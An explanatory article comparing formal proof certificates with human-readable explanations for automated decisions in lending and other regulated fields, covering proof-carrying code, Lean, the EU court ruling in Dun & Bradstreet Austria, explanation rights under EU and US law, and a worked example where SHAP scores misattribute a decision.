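# Machine-checkable certificates and human-readable explanations for AI decisions in regulated settings

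## What a certificate is, what an explanation is, and who asks for them

Machine-checkable certificates and human-readable explanations are two ways to justify a decision by an AI system. A certificate is a formal object, usually a mathematical proof or something close to one, that a small program can check. An explanation is an account of the decision that a person can read. Demand for both is strongest in regulated fields such as lending, aviation, medicine and securities trading, where a firm may have to answer for a decision to the person it affects, a regulator or a judge. Certificates grew out of research on proving programs correct. Research on explanations goes back to the rule-based expert systems of early AI, and interest in it revived when neural networks began to make decisions that nobody could trace.

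### One refusal, justified twice

Suppose a bank lends under the rule "debt payments may not exceed 43% of income". An applicant's file shows a monthly income of €4,000 and monthly debt payments of €1,840, including the new loan. The bank's software refuses the loan.

The bank could justify the refusal with a certificate containing the rule in formal notation, the applicant's numbers, and a proof that the rule gives a refusal for those numbers. With *d* for monthly debt payments and *i* for monthly income, the rule is that an application is eligible if and only if 100 × *d* ≤ 43 × *i*. The applicant's numbers are *d* = 1,840 and *i* = 4,000. The proof is that 100 × 1,840 = 184,000, which is larger than 43 × 4,000 = 172,000, so the application is not eligible. A program of a few lines can repeat these steps.

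The bank could also send a letter that the applicant can read without software: "Your debt payments would come to 46% of your income. We do not lend above 43%."

A certificate and an explanation can go wrong in different ways. Whoever read the payslips might have missed a regular bonus, so that the applicant really earns €4,400. The true ratio would then be just under 42% and the rule would allow the loan, but the program would still accept the certificate because the proof concerns the numbers in the file. Or the software might never have applied the 43% rule. Instead, a trained model might have given the applicant's postcode a low score, and a clerk might have filled in the letter afterwards from a template. The letter's arithmetic would be right, but it would give a false reason for the refusal. The certificate would still be valid, because it proves only that the refusal agrees with the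 rule, however the refusal was produced.

A *certificate* lets a checker confirm a stated property of a model, an output or an action without trusting whoever produced the certificate. The *checker* is a small program that accepts or rejects the certificate; it does not search for proofs. The *specification* is the property written in a formal language, which for the loan is the inequality. Translating the bank's sentence into that inequality involves choices, such as whether income means income before or after tax. An *input assumption* is a fact that the certificate relies on but does not prove, like the €4,000. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee the property: the checker, the specification, the input assumptions and the computer that runs the check.

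### Why checking is easier than finding

In the loan case, finding the proof takes no more work than checking it, but finding a proof usually takes much more. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take many divisions, while checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how the numbers were found.

Computer scientists turned this gap into a security method in the 1990s. An operating system sometimes has reason to run a program from an untrusted source in its kernel, the most privileged part of the system, where a faulty program can do great damage. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the program's supplier attach a proof that it is safe. Necula set out the general method in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

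1. The host publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe. A program may, for instance, read memory only at valid addresses.
2. The producer computes a logical formula from the program and the policy. If the formula holds, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula by any available means and attaches the proof.
3. The host computes the formula again, from the code that actually arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
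4. The host runs the program as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

An attacker gains nothing by tampering, because the host recomputes the formula itself. A change to the code normally changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. Necula contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which shows who supplied the code, so the host must trust a supplier who may be careless or malicious. With a proof, the host relies on its own policy and on its checker, whose core could fit in a couple of pages of code. Packet filters (small programs that select network traffic for an application) with attached proofs also ran ten times faster than equivalent filters written in an interpreted language designed for safety.

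The hard work remains, but the producer now does it. Necula offered the ease of checking as an intuition, not a theorem, and doubted that general-purpose verification would scale to programs of realistic size. He thought it more promising to have the compiler write the proof while it translates the program. His later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, reports that one version of the method had by then handled very large programs. The chapter also lists what a host must check: that the argument follows the agreed rules of proof, that it concerns the host's policy, and that it matches the code in hand. Similarly, a bank's auditor would want to check that the arithmetic is sound, that it applies the 43% rule and not some other rule, and that it uses this applicant's file.

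Lean, a proof assistant, applies the same division of labour to mathematics and software. People use it to write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs. Large, complicated programs called tactics search for proofs, and their results must be written in the kernel's language for the kernel to check. A bug in a tactic may therefore prevent a user from getting a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false statement. The same holds if an AI system does the searching.

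Checking also takes little computing time in practice. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of checkers, measures how long each takes to check Mathlib, a mathematics library built by hundreds of contributors over years. In the round under way in late 2026, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes of computing time, and the fastest independent checker took 63 seconds.

### What the checker cannot settle

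An accepted proof is only as reliable as the trusted base, which includes the kernel. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and hence of any statement. According to the release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not share this bug but had recently had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both. Using several independent checkers makes a wrong acceptance less likely but does not rule it out.

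A more ordinary risk is that the theorem states the wrong thing. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean checks only the first. For proofs from sources that may try to deceive, among which the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs, it recommends that a trusted party write the statement and the untrusted party supply only the proof. The trusted party can still get the statement wrong. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, points out that anyone who extends a proof about a program to the behaviour of the compiled version must also trust the compiler. A bank's proof that its lending rule is correct therefore does not establish that the software in its data centre applies the rule correctly.

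Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, builds these limits into the definition of a valid certificate. Lean's kernel must accept the certificate, and a list of everything the proof assumes must contain only Lean's three standard axioms and assumptions that the certificate declares by name. This rules out the easiest way to cheat, which is to put a placeholder where the argument should be. It also lets a reader find the assumptions and reject them one at a time. Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, calls the result computational verification, meaning that a stated property holds of an output, given the inputs. He does not attempt semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct about the world.

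### Models, outputs, actions, and two things that are not proofs

A proof about a whole model covers every possible input. For the lending rule, one can prove that a rise in income never makes an eligible applicant ineligible. If 100 × *d* ≤ 43 × *i* and the new income *i′* is at least *i*, then 100 × *d* ≤ 43 × *i′*. A proof of the same kind can be very hard to find for a neural network.

A proof about one output, such as the certificate of refusal, covers one applicant and leaves the next one open.

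A proof about one action must exist before that action changes anything in the world. The bank might let its software pay out money only with a proof that an approved application exists for that amount. In Koomullil's design, a language model only proposes actions in a fixed format, and a small program blocks any that fail their formal conditions. In a test on an isolated file system, the program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions the experimenter injected, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and none of the harmless ones. The other third got through because the formal conditions were too narrow to cover them, even though every proof was valid.

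A statistical guarantee is about frequencies. A bank might test its model on past loans and conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of the borrowers it approves will default. This doesn't establish whether a particular refusal was right, and it depends on future borrowers resembling past ones. A checker could confirm the calculation but would have to assume the resemblance. Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores accurate without labelled data from outside.

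A conformity mark is an auditor's statement that a system met some standard when examined. Anyone who relies on it is trusting the auditor's competence and honesty, much as the host in Necula's comparison trusts a signature, because they cannot repeat the examination by looking at the mark. The mark also doesn't show that the system in use today is the one the auditor saw. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) sketch a remedy in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Secure hardware would issue a signed record of the system under audit, a public registry would hold it, and each later output would come with a record to compare against it. They call these records certificates, but they are attestations, meaning signed evidence of which model or program ran and on what input. An attestation doesn't prove that the model is any good, but it can tie a proof about a model to the output the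 applicant receives. The obstacles they name are the heavy computation required and the possibility that developers will change their systems more often than auditors examine them.

### Explanations, faithful and otherwise

An *explanation* is an account, meant for a person, of why a system produced an output. Its *faithfulness* is how closely it reflects what determined that output. A *post-hoc explanation* is generated after the decision by a method separate from the one that made the decision. A *rationalisation* is an explanation that sounds plausible but does not reflect what determined the output.

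A post-hoc explanation is one produced after the decision, and it is a rationalisation only if it is not true of the system. A clerk who looks up the real ground for a refusal and writes it down the next day has produced a post-hoc explanation that is faithful. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) combines the two ideas in the term "post-hoc rationalisation", which it contrasts with "introspective" explanation drawn from the decision process itself.

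Their underlying worry is still valid. Many explanations can fit a given decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. The reader of a post-hoc explanation often cannot tell whether it is that one. In general, the only way to find where the explanation departs from the model is to try more inputs.

One response is to use a model simple enough to read directly. The 43% rule is such a model, and so is a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The path through the tree is both the computation and its explanation. This works only while the model stays small, because an explanation must be usable as well as faithful. Sheh and Monteath observe that one could print every weight and activation of a neural network and call that an introspective explanation, but nobody would understand it.

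Explanations also differ in how much they contain. "Your income and your debts mattered most" names only the attributes. Many popular methods do the same, including SHAP scores, which give each input feature a number for its contribution. "Your debts exceed 43% of your income" also shows how the attributes entered the decision. Neither explains why the limit is 43%. For a trained model, that would require explaining how the model was derived from its data, a kind of explanation that Sheh and Monteath found largely missing from the literature in 2018. The certificate does not justify the limit either, since it shows only that the rule was met or broken.

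### Who wants an answer, and what for

The applicant has to decide whether to accept the refusal, contest it, correct a mistake, or change something and apply again. For most of these options, a letter is more useful to her than a proof. She is also the person most likely to notice that the income figure is wrong, which no checker can do, so a certificate that hides its inputs from her prevents the best available check on them.

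The operator, here the bank, has to find faults and predict what its software will do next. It also has to check actions such as payments before they take effect, which favours a check that a machine can run in milliseconds. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation is particularly harmful to the operator because its engineers will repair the wrong thing.

An auditor deals with thousands of decisions and may not have full access to the model. The auditor can run a checker over every file but cannot feasibly read every letter. They use their own judgement to compare the specification with the policy the bank claims to follow.

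A court has to decide whether the bank was entitled to use its rule and whether it followed that rule in this case. If the parties agree on the facts, a certificate can nearly settle the second question. A judge who decides whether a bonus counts as "income" is interpreting a word, and is therefore deciding whether the specification was right. What the law requires the bank to tell the applicant is a separate question.

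Sheh and Monteath similarly distinguish between uses of explanations. They think that when a household robot puzzles its owner, an explanation the owner will accept may be better than the true one, but that compliance and investigations after a failure require the true reason.

We can compare such different justifications, whether the case concerns a loan, an aircraft or a trade, by asking what each one establishes, about what, on which assumptions, and who can check it. The answers for the invented refusal follow.

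| | Certificate | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| What is established? | The rule, applied to the recorded figures, requires a refusal | Nothing is proved; the bank states its reason |
| About what? | One output | One output |
| On which assumptions? | The figures are right, the inequality captures the bank's rule, and the checker works | The figures are right, and the stated reason is the real one |
| Who can check it? | Anyone with the certificate and a checker; the applicant can check the figures | The applicant can check the figures and the percentage; only someone with access to the bank's system can check the reason |

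## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells them. The customer, called CK in court papers, tried to find out how the company had reached this result. Her case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, on what a company must tell a person in her position.

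CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. If a company makes a purely automated decision about someone that has legal or similarly significant effects, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### What the company told CK

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, and lost in October 2019. The Federal Administrative Court noted that the company had told CK it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had forecast her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to act. The city considered that the company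 had met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide what the company had to tell her. The court appointed an expert, who listed four items: the personal data used, the formula behind the score, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information.

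The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the company's account was false. The information the company had sent CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay even €10 a month. If the court was right, "equal weighting" was a rationalisation, because it described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal of her contract.

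The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to tell CK, and whether she had to be able to verify that the decision rested on what it told her. It also asked what should happen if disclosing this information would expose trade secrets or other people's data.

The Court of Justice paused the case while it decided another one about credit scores, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023). According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), the Court held that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to a score if the scoring company's client "draws strongly" on it when the client makes, carries out or ends a contract. The Court rejected the argument that the scoring company only supplies a number and its client makes the decision. The ruling did not settle what an explanation must contain, so CK's case resumed.

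### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used CK's personal data to produce her credit profile. The explanation must let CK understand which of her data the company used, and it must be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

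The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the subject of an automated decision state her point of view and contest the decision, and she cannot do either properly unless she understands the reasons for it. The Court therefore found that neither disclosing the algorithm nor describing every step in detail is enough. CK might have the full formula for a complex calculation and still not know what to say to the phone company, so the formula on the expert's list would not have satisfied the duty to explain. The Court added that a company cannot escape this duty by pointing to the complexity of its system. It also cited official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm.

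The Court did suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. In the invented loan case, the bank might write, "We would have approved the loan if your monthly debt payments had been €1,720 or less", which is 43% of €4,000. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

If the company had never given CK the profile behind the refusal, she could obtain it through the general right of access to personal data. The company would also have to explain why that profile contradicted the "equal weighting" result. CK's right to check that her recorded data were correct also comes from the general right of access, not from the right to an explanation.

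The words "actually applied" rule out a rationalisation, however readable. But the Court did not adopt the Vienna court's view that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. She is entitled to a true explanation, but may have to rely on someone else to check that it is true.

### Trade secrets

According to the Court of Justice, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or data about other people must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

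Courts in the United States have been more willing to accept secrecy. Górski cites *Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. The courts accepted that the program's workings would remain unexplained because the decision had a separate rationale.

### Would a certificate have satisfied the Court?

A certificate alone would almost certainly not have satisfied CK's right to an explanation. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a formal version of its scoring rule, her recorded data, and a proof that the rule gives her score. If a complex formula is not an intelligible explanation, attaching a proof does not make it one.

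The company would also need an attestation tying the proof to the refusal. Without one, it could prove that equal weighting gives CK a very good score, even though the operator had acted on a different profile.

The same certificate could be more useful to the authority or court that examines the confidential material, because its officials must check whether the letter describes the system correctly. The form of explanation that the Court suggested suits this task. "Payments of €1,720 or less would have led to approval" is a precise claim about the lending rule, and its proof is short. If *d* is at most 1,720, then 100 × *d* is at most 172,000, which is 43 × 4,000. The applicant could read the sentence while the authority ran the checker. The judgment does not require this arrangement, and the authority would still need to establish that the formal rule matched the software in use.

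### Two newer European rights

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also state her point of view and ask for a review.

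The directive's threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, as Górski points out, because automated processing need only be "involved". A lender cannot avoid the duty by having a clerk approve each refusal. CK would probably gain nothing from the directive, because its definition of credit excludes continuing services that customers pay for in instalments as they receive them, such as an ordinary phone contract.

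Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers more than credit decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system for one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide this right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring.

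The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is less certain, but it appears to be 2 August 2026, the act's general date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties concerning Annex III systems from that date to 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates.

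The right may be weak in practice until the end of 2027. Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the act, so a company could argue that no Annex III system is legally "high-risk" yet and that Article 86 doesn't apply to any of them. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless a system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer that keeps an old recruitment system unchanged might owe no explanation under Article 86 for years, although the GDPR could still require one.

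These provisions all leave room for dispute over how specific an explanation must be. A global explanation describes how a model weighs factors across all applicants, and a local one gives the reasons for one applicant's result. The two can differ, since income might carry half the weight in the model overall while credit history decides a particular case. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only global weights under the GDPR. The Advocate General in *SCHUFA*, who advises the Court of Justice, wanted both kinds of explanation. The Amsterdam ruling dates from 2023. The Court of Justice has since said in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the right covers the result of the decision as well as the mechanism, which favours the Advocate General's view.

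### Specific reasons in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender must give the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. It is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

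This resembles the European requirement to explain what the company "actually applied", but requires less detail. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "Debt too high in relation to income" without giving the 43%. The applicant cannot learn from such a notice how far she was from approval.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the rule to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason isn't listed. The circulars only interpret the regulation, so the duty to give reasons does not depend on whether the circulars remain in force.

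Colorado's 2024 AI act covered decisions about credit and in other fields, such as employment and housing. As first passed, it required organisations to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much the AI system had contributed, and to let people correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature has since amended the act, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

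### Do explanation methods meet these duties?

The laws do not prescribe a technique. Companies with complex models often use post-hoc methods such as SHAP scores, and legal scholars have begun to ask whether these methods produce what the law requires. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability, and concluded that each legal basis calls for different properties. A method that suits a product safety engineer may therefore be little help in answering someone like CK. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber have since published a systematic review of the literature that tries to connect law and explanation methods. The review found that this literature mostly fails to do so, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) on the blog SmarterArticles.

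*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more hopeful. It matches the known properties of explanation methods with the requirements of the AI Act and ranks the methods by their potential for compliance. It defines an explanation as something that answers an explicit or implicit question in a way that helps someone understand. The explanation need not be tailored to each recipient, because the law can take an "average" customer as its standard. This makes readability easier to achieve, but a method with the right properties can still produce a false account of a particular refusal.

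Many post-hoc methods build a simpler approximation of the model. Researchers measure its fidelity as the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, observe that this share is always below one. Suppose the approximation agrees with the model on 95 of 100 applicants. The person asking for an explanation may be one of the other five, and the high average will not help her. Even if the two agree on her case, the approximation may have reached the result for different reasons.

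The law also does not settle who should check an explanation. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring* that current rules do not make clear what counts as a sufficient explanation or how anyone can verify its fidelity to the model. Explanation techniques often allow several plausible accounts of the same decision, so a lender can choose the one that suits it. Bauer and colleagues propose an intermediary institution that would translate the behaviour of confidential models into standard disclosures for consumers and supervisors.

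Górski doubts that better technical explanations would help consumers much. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance without substantive effect. He argues that the methods serve the developers who use them to find faults. In earlier research, lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which an AI system had highlighted the passages most relevant to its classification. Górski's paper is a legal analysis that also draws on his experience of building explanation systems, and it reports no new experiment.

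Górski thinks the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. He compares a refused borrower to the parties in a court case, who expect the judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument from them to the ruling, rather than a description of her brain activity. *An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic about the same mismatch between legal and machine reasoning, and argues that rights to an explanation offer misleading reassurance.

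A justification may be a rationalisation. We tolerate this in judges partly because a higher court can overturn a ruling whose stated reasons do not support it. A lender's letter has no such check unless someone can test the stated reasons against a fixed rule and against what the software did. Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models sometimes invent facts. The rules might ensure that the argument is sound, but not that the software produced the score that way, which the Court's phrase "actually applied" seems to require.

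Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) raise a different objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They ask what a person would need to know to get a wrong decision overturned, and they define "wrong" in two ways. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A refusal is normatively incorrect if *y* = 1, but nobody can observe *y* in advance. The lender therefore approves people whose probability of repaying, given their features *x*, exceeds a threshold τ. A refusal is epistemically incorrect if the true probability *p*(*x*) is above τ, even if the applicant would have defaulted through bad luck.

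The lender does not know *p* either. It has a trained model's estimate, *p̂*, and a record of the applicant's features, *x̃*, which may contain errors. It refuses the loan if *p̂*(*x̃*) is no higher than τ. Popular explanation methods show how *p̂* behaves near *x̃*. They contain no information about *p* or *y*, so they cannot by themselves show that the refusal was wrong. A certificate proving that the model gives this output for these recorded features has the same limitation.

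An applicant can combine an explanation with her own common sense. If she learns that the model would approve somebody almost identical to her, she might reasonably think that they should both receive the same answer. The model has then probably made a mistake, but that mistake may be approving the other person. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations and such intuitions together reveal errors somewhere among her case and similar ones, but don't give sufficient grounds for reversing the decision about her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), however, argues that additional procedural support would make counterfactual explanations more suitable for contesting decisions.

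Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by the lender's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. The recorded features may be wrong, and correcting them would change the result. The lender may have neglected a fact about the applicant that would overturn the decision. Several models with equal empirical and theoretical support may also disagree about the applicant. They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence.

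CK may have had evidence of the last kind, since one calculation gave her very good credit standing and another classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. Whether this was enough to contest the refusal depends on whether the "equal weighting" calculation predicted payment as well as the one behind the refusal. To find out, she would need to know how each had performed on past customers, which an explanation of her own score would not include.

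## A small model where importance scores mislead and a proved explanation does not

CK was entitled to a true account of how a company had used her data. To produce such an account, many companies would start with software that gives each input feature an importance score. These scores are hard to check for a large model, but when a model has only two features and four possible inputs, a reader can work out by hand what determined an output and compare the scores with it.

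### How LIME and SHAP score features

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a model's output for one input by approximating the model near that input with a simple linear formula. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals. But in tests by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), its formulas systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for the input they were supposed to explain.

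SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows from game theory and treats features as players. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley studied how players who earn something together should divide it when each player's contribution depends on who else is present. In his solution, the players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over all possible joining orders.

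This requires a value for every set of features, including sets that leave some features out. SHAP uses the average output over all inputs that agree with the applicant's on the features in the set:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*z*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S* ]

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the applicant's input, *S* is the set of features, and E is the average over possible inputs *z*. With *n* features, the SHAP score of feature *i* is

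φ(*i*) = Σ *w*(*S*) × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ], where *w*(*S*) = |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

The sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. The bracket is the change in the average output from adding feature *i* to *S*, and the weight *w*(*S*) is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The features' scores add up to the applicant's output minus the average output.

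SHAP scores are easy to interpret for a linear model. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose a credit score loses 2 points for each percentage point of the debt-to-income ratio, and the average ratio is 30%. An applicant with a ratio of 46% gets a SHAP score of −32 for this feature. The scores are harder to interpret when the effect of one feature depends on another.

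### A zero for the feature that decides

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a model with two features, each of which is 0 or 1. For illustration, suppose the output is a surcharge, in percentage points, on a loan's interest rate. Borrowers in a fixed-price scheme (feature 1) all pay 1 point. Other borrowers pay 1.5 points if they have ever missed a payment (feature 2) and get a discount of 0.5 points if they have not.

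| In the scheme? (feature 1) | Missed a payment? (feature 2) | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The borrower in question belongs to the scheme and has missed a payment. Her input is (1,1) and she pays 1 point. If all four inputs are equally common, the averages that SHAP needs are:

- *v*(∅) = (1 + 1 + 3/2 − 1/2) / 4 = 3/4, with neither feature known
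- *v*({1}) = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, with only her membership known
- *v*({2}) = (1 + 3/2) / 2 = 5/4, with only her missed payment known
- *v*({1,2}) = 1, with both known

With two features, there are two joining orders and each weight is 1/2. The scores are therefore

φ(1) = 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

φ(2) = 1/2 × (5/4 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/4 + 0 = 1/4

The borrower would still pay a surcharge of 1 point if she had never missed a payment, and she would pay 3/2 points if she left the scheme. If she received these scores, she would probably conclude that her missed payment had raised her surcharge and that her membership had made no difference. A lender that took its "principal reason" from the highest score would give her the wrong reason.

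The scores contain no sampling or rounding error. Membership raises the average by 1/4 if it joins first and lowers it by 1/4 if it joins second. These effects cancel out, so its score is 0.

The exact zero depends on how common the inputs are. Let *p* be the share of borrowers in the scheme and *q* the share who have missed a payment, and suppose the two are independent. The same calculation gives membership a score of 1/2 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*q*) and the missed payment a score of (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*). Membership gets exactly 0 only if *q* is 1/2 or everyone is in the scheme. The ranking is wrong over a much wider range, because the missed payment gets the larger score, ignoring signs, whenever *q* is below 3/4.

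The three researchers introduced the example in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). Because yes-or-no features might seem artificial, they have since built models that use real-valued features and have the same defect. One of these is Lipschitz-continuous, so its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The feature that determines the output again gets a score of 0, and the other gets 1/2.

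### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Logic offers a more direct way to say what determined an output. A set of features *X* is sufficient if fixing those features at the applicant's values fixes the output:

for every input *z*, if *z* agrees with *x* on *X*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set of features that would become insufficient if any feature were dropped. Huang and Marques-Silva note in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that one can read such an explanation as a rule. In the example, the rule is "if the borrower is in the scheme, the surcharge is 1 point".

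A *contrastive explanation* identifies what would have to change. It is a set *Y* such that changing only the features in *Y* can alter the output, while no smaller part of *Y* would be enough:

for some input *z*, *z* agrees with *x* on every feature outside *Y*, and *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

It lists the features to change, whereas a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values. With two features, there are only four sets to try.

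| Set | Does fixing it fix the output? | Can changing only this set alter the output? |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | No, the output varies | No |
| {1} | Yes, members always pay 1 | Yes, (0,1) gives 3/2 |
| {2} | No, (0,1) gives 3/2 | No, (1,0) still gives 1 |
| {1,2} | Yes, but {1} is enough | Yes, but {1} is enough |

The only abductive explanation is {1}, which is also the only contrastive explanation. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. Membership is therefore relevant and the missed payment is not, the reverse of what the SHAP scores suggest.

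The two kinds of explanation usually differ. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant has high debt and either no guarantor or a short credit history (or both). An applicant with all three problems has two abductive explanations, {debt, guarantor} and {debt, history}, because either pair ensures the refusal. She also has two contrastive explanations, {debt} and {guarantor, history}, because she could reverse the refusal by reducing her debt, or by finding a guarantor and building a longer history.

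Each list can be worked out from the other. A *hitting set* of a list of sets contains at least one member of every set on the list, and it is minimal if none of its members can be removed without missing a set on the list. The minimal hitting sets of {debt} and {guarantor, history} are {debt, guarantor} and {debt, history}, which are the abductive explanations. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of those two pairs are {debt} and {guarantor, history}.

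This holds for every model. If a set *X* contained nothing from some contrastive explanation *Y*, changing the features in *Y* while holding *X* fixed could change the output, so *X* would not be sufficient. If *X* contains something from every contrastive explanation, changing only the features outside *X* cannot change the output, so *X* is sufficient. Software that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore derive all those of the other kind without running the model again, and a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one.

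Contrastive explanations come close to the kind of answer that the Court of Justice suggested for CK.

### Turning the explanation into a certificate

An abductive explanation is a claim about every input that shares the listed features, and such a claim can be proved. For the borrower in the scheme, the proof consists of two cases, *f*(1,1) = 1 and *f*(1,0) = 1, which a checker can verify by running the model on both inputs. To confirm that the explanation lists no unnecessary features, the checker needs one counterexample for each listed feature. Here the input (0,1), whose output is 3/2, shows that membership cannot be left out.

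Most models have far too many inputs to list. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes a standard method for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

1. Software translates every path through every tree into a logical formula, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree's output is 1".
2. It adds the applicant's values for the features in the proposed explanation, and the statement that the model's decision is different from hers.
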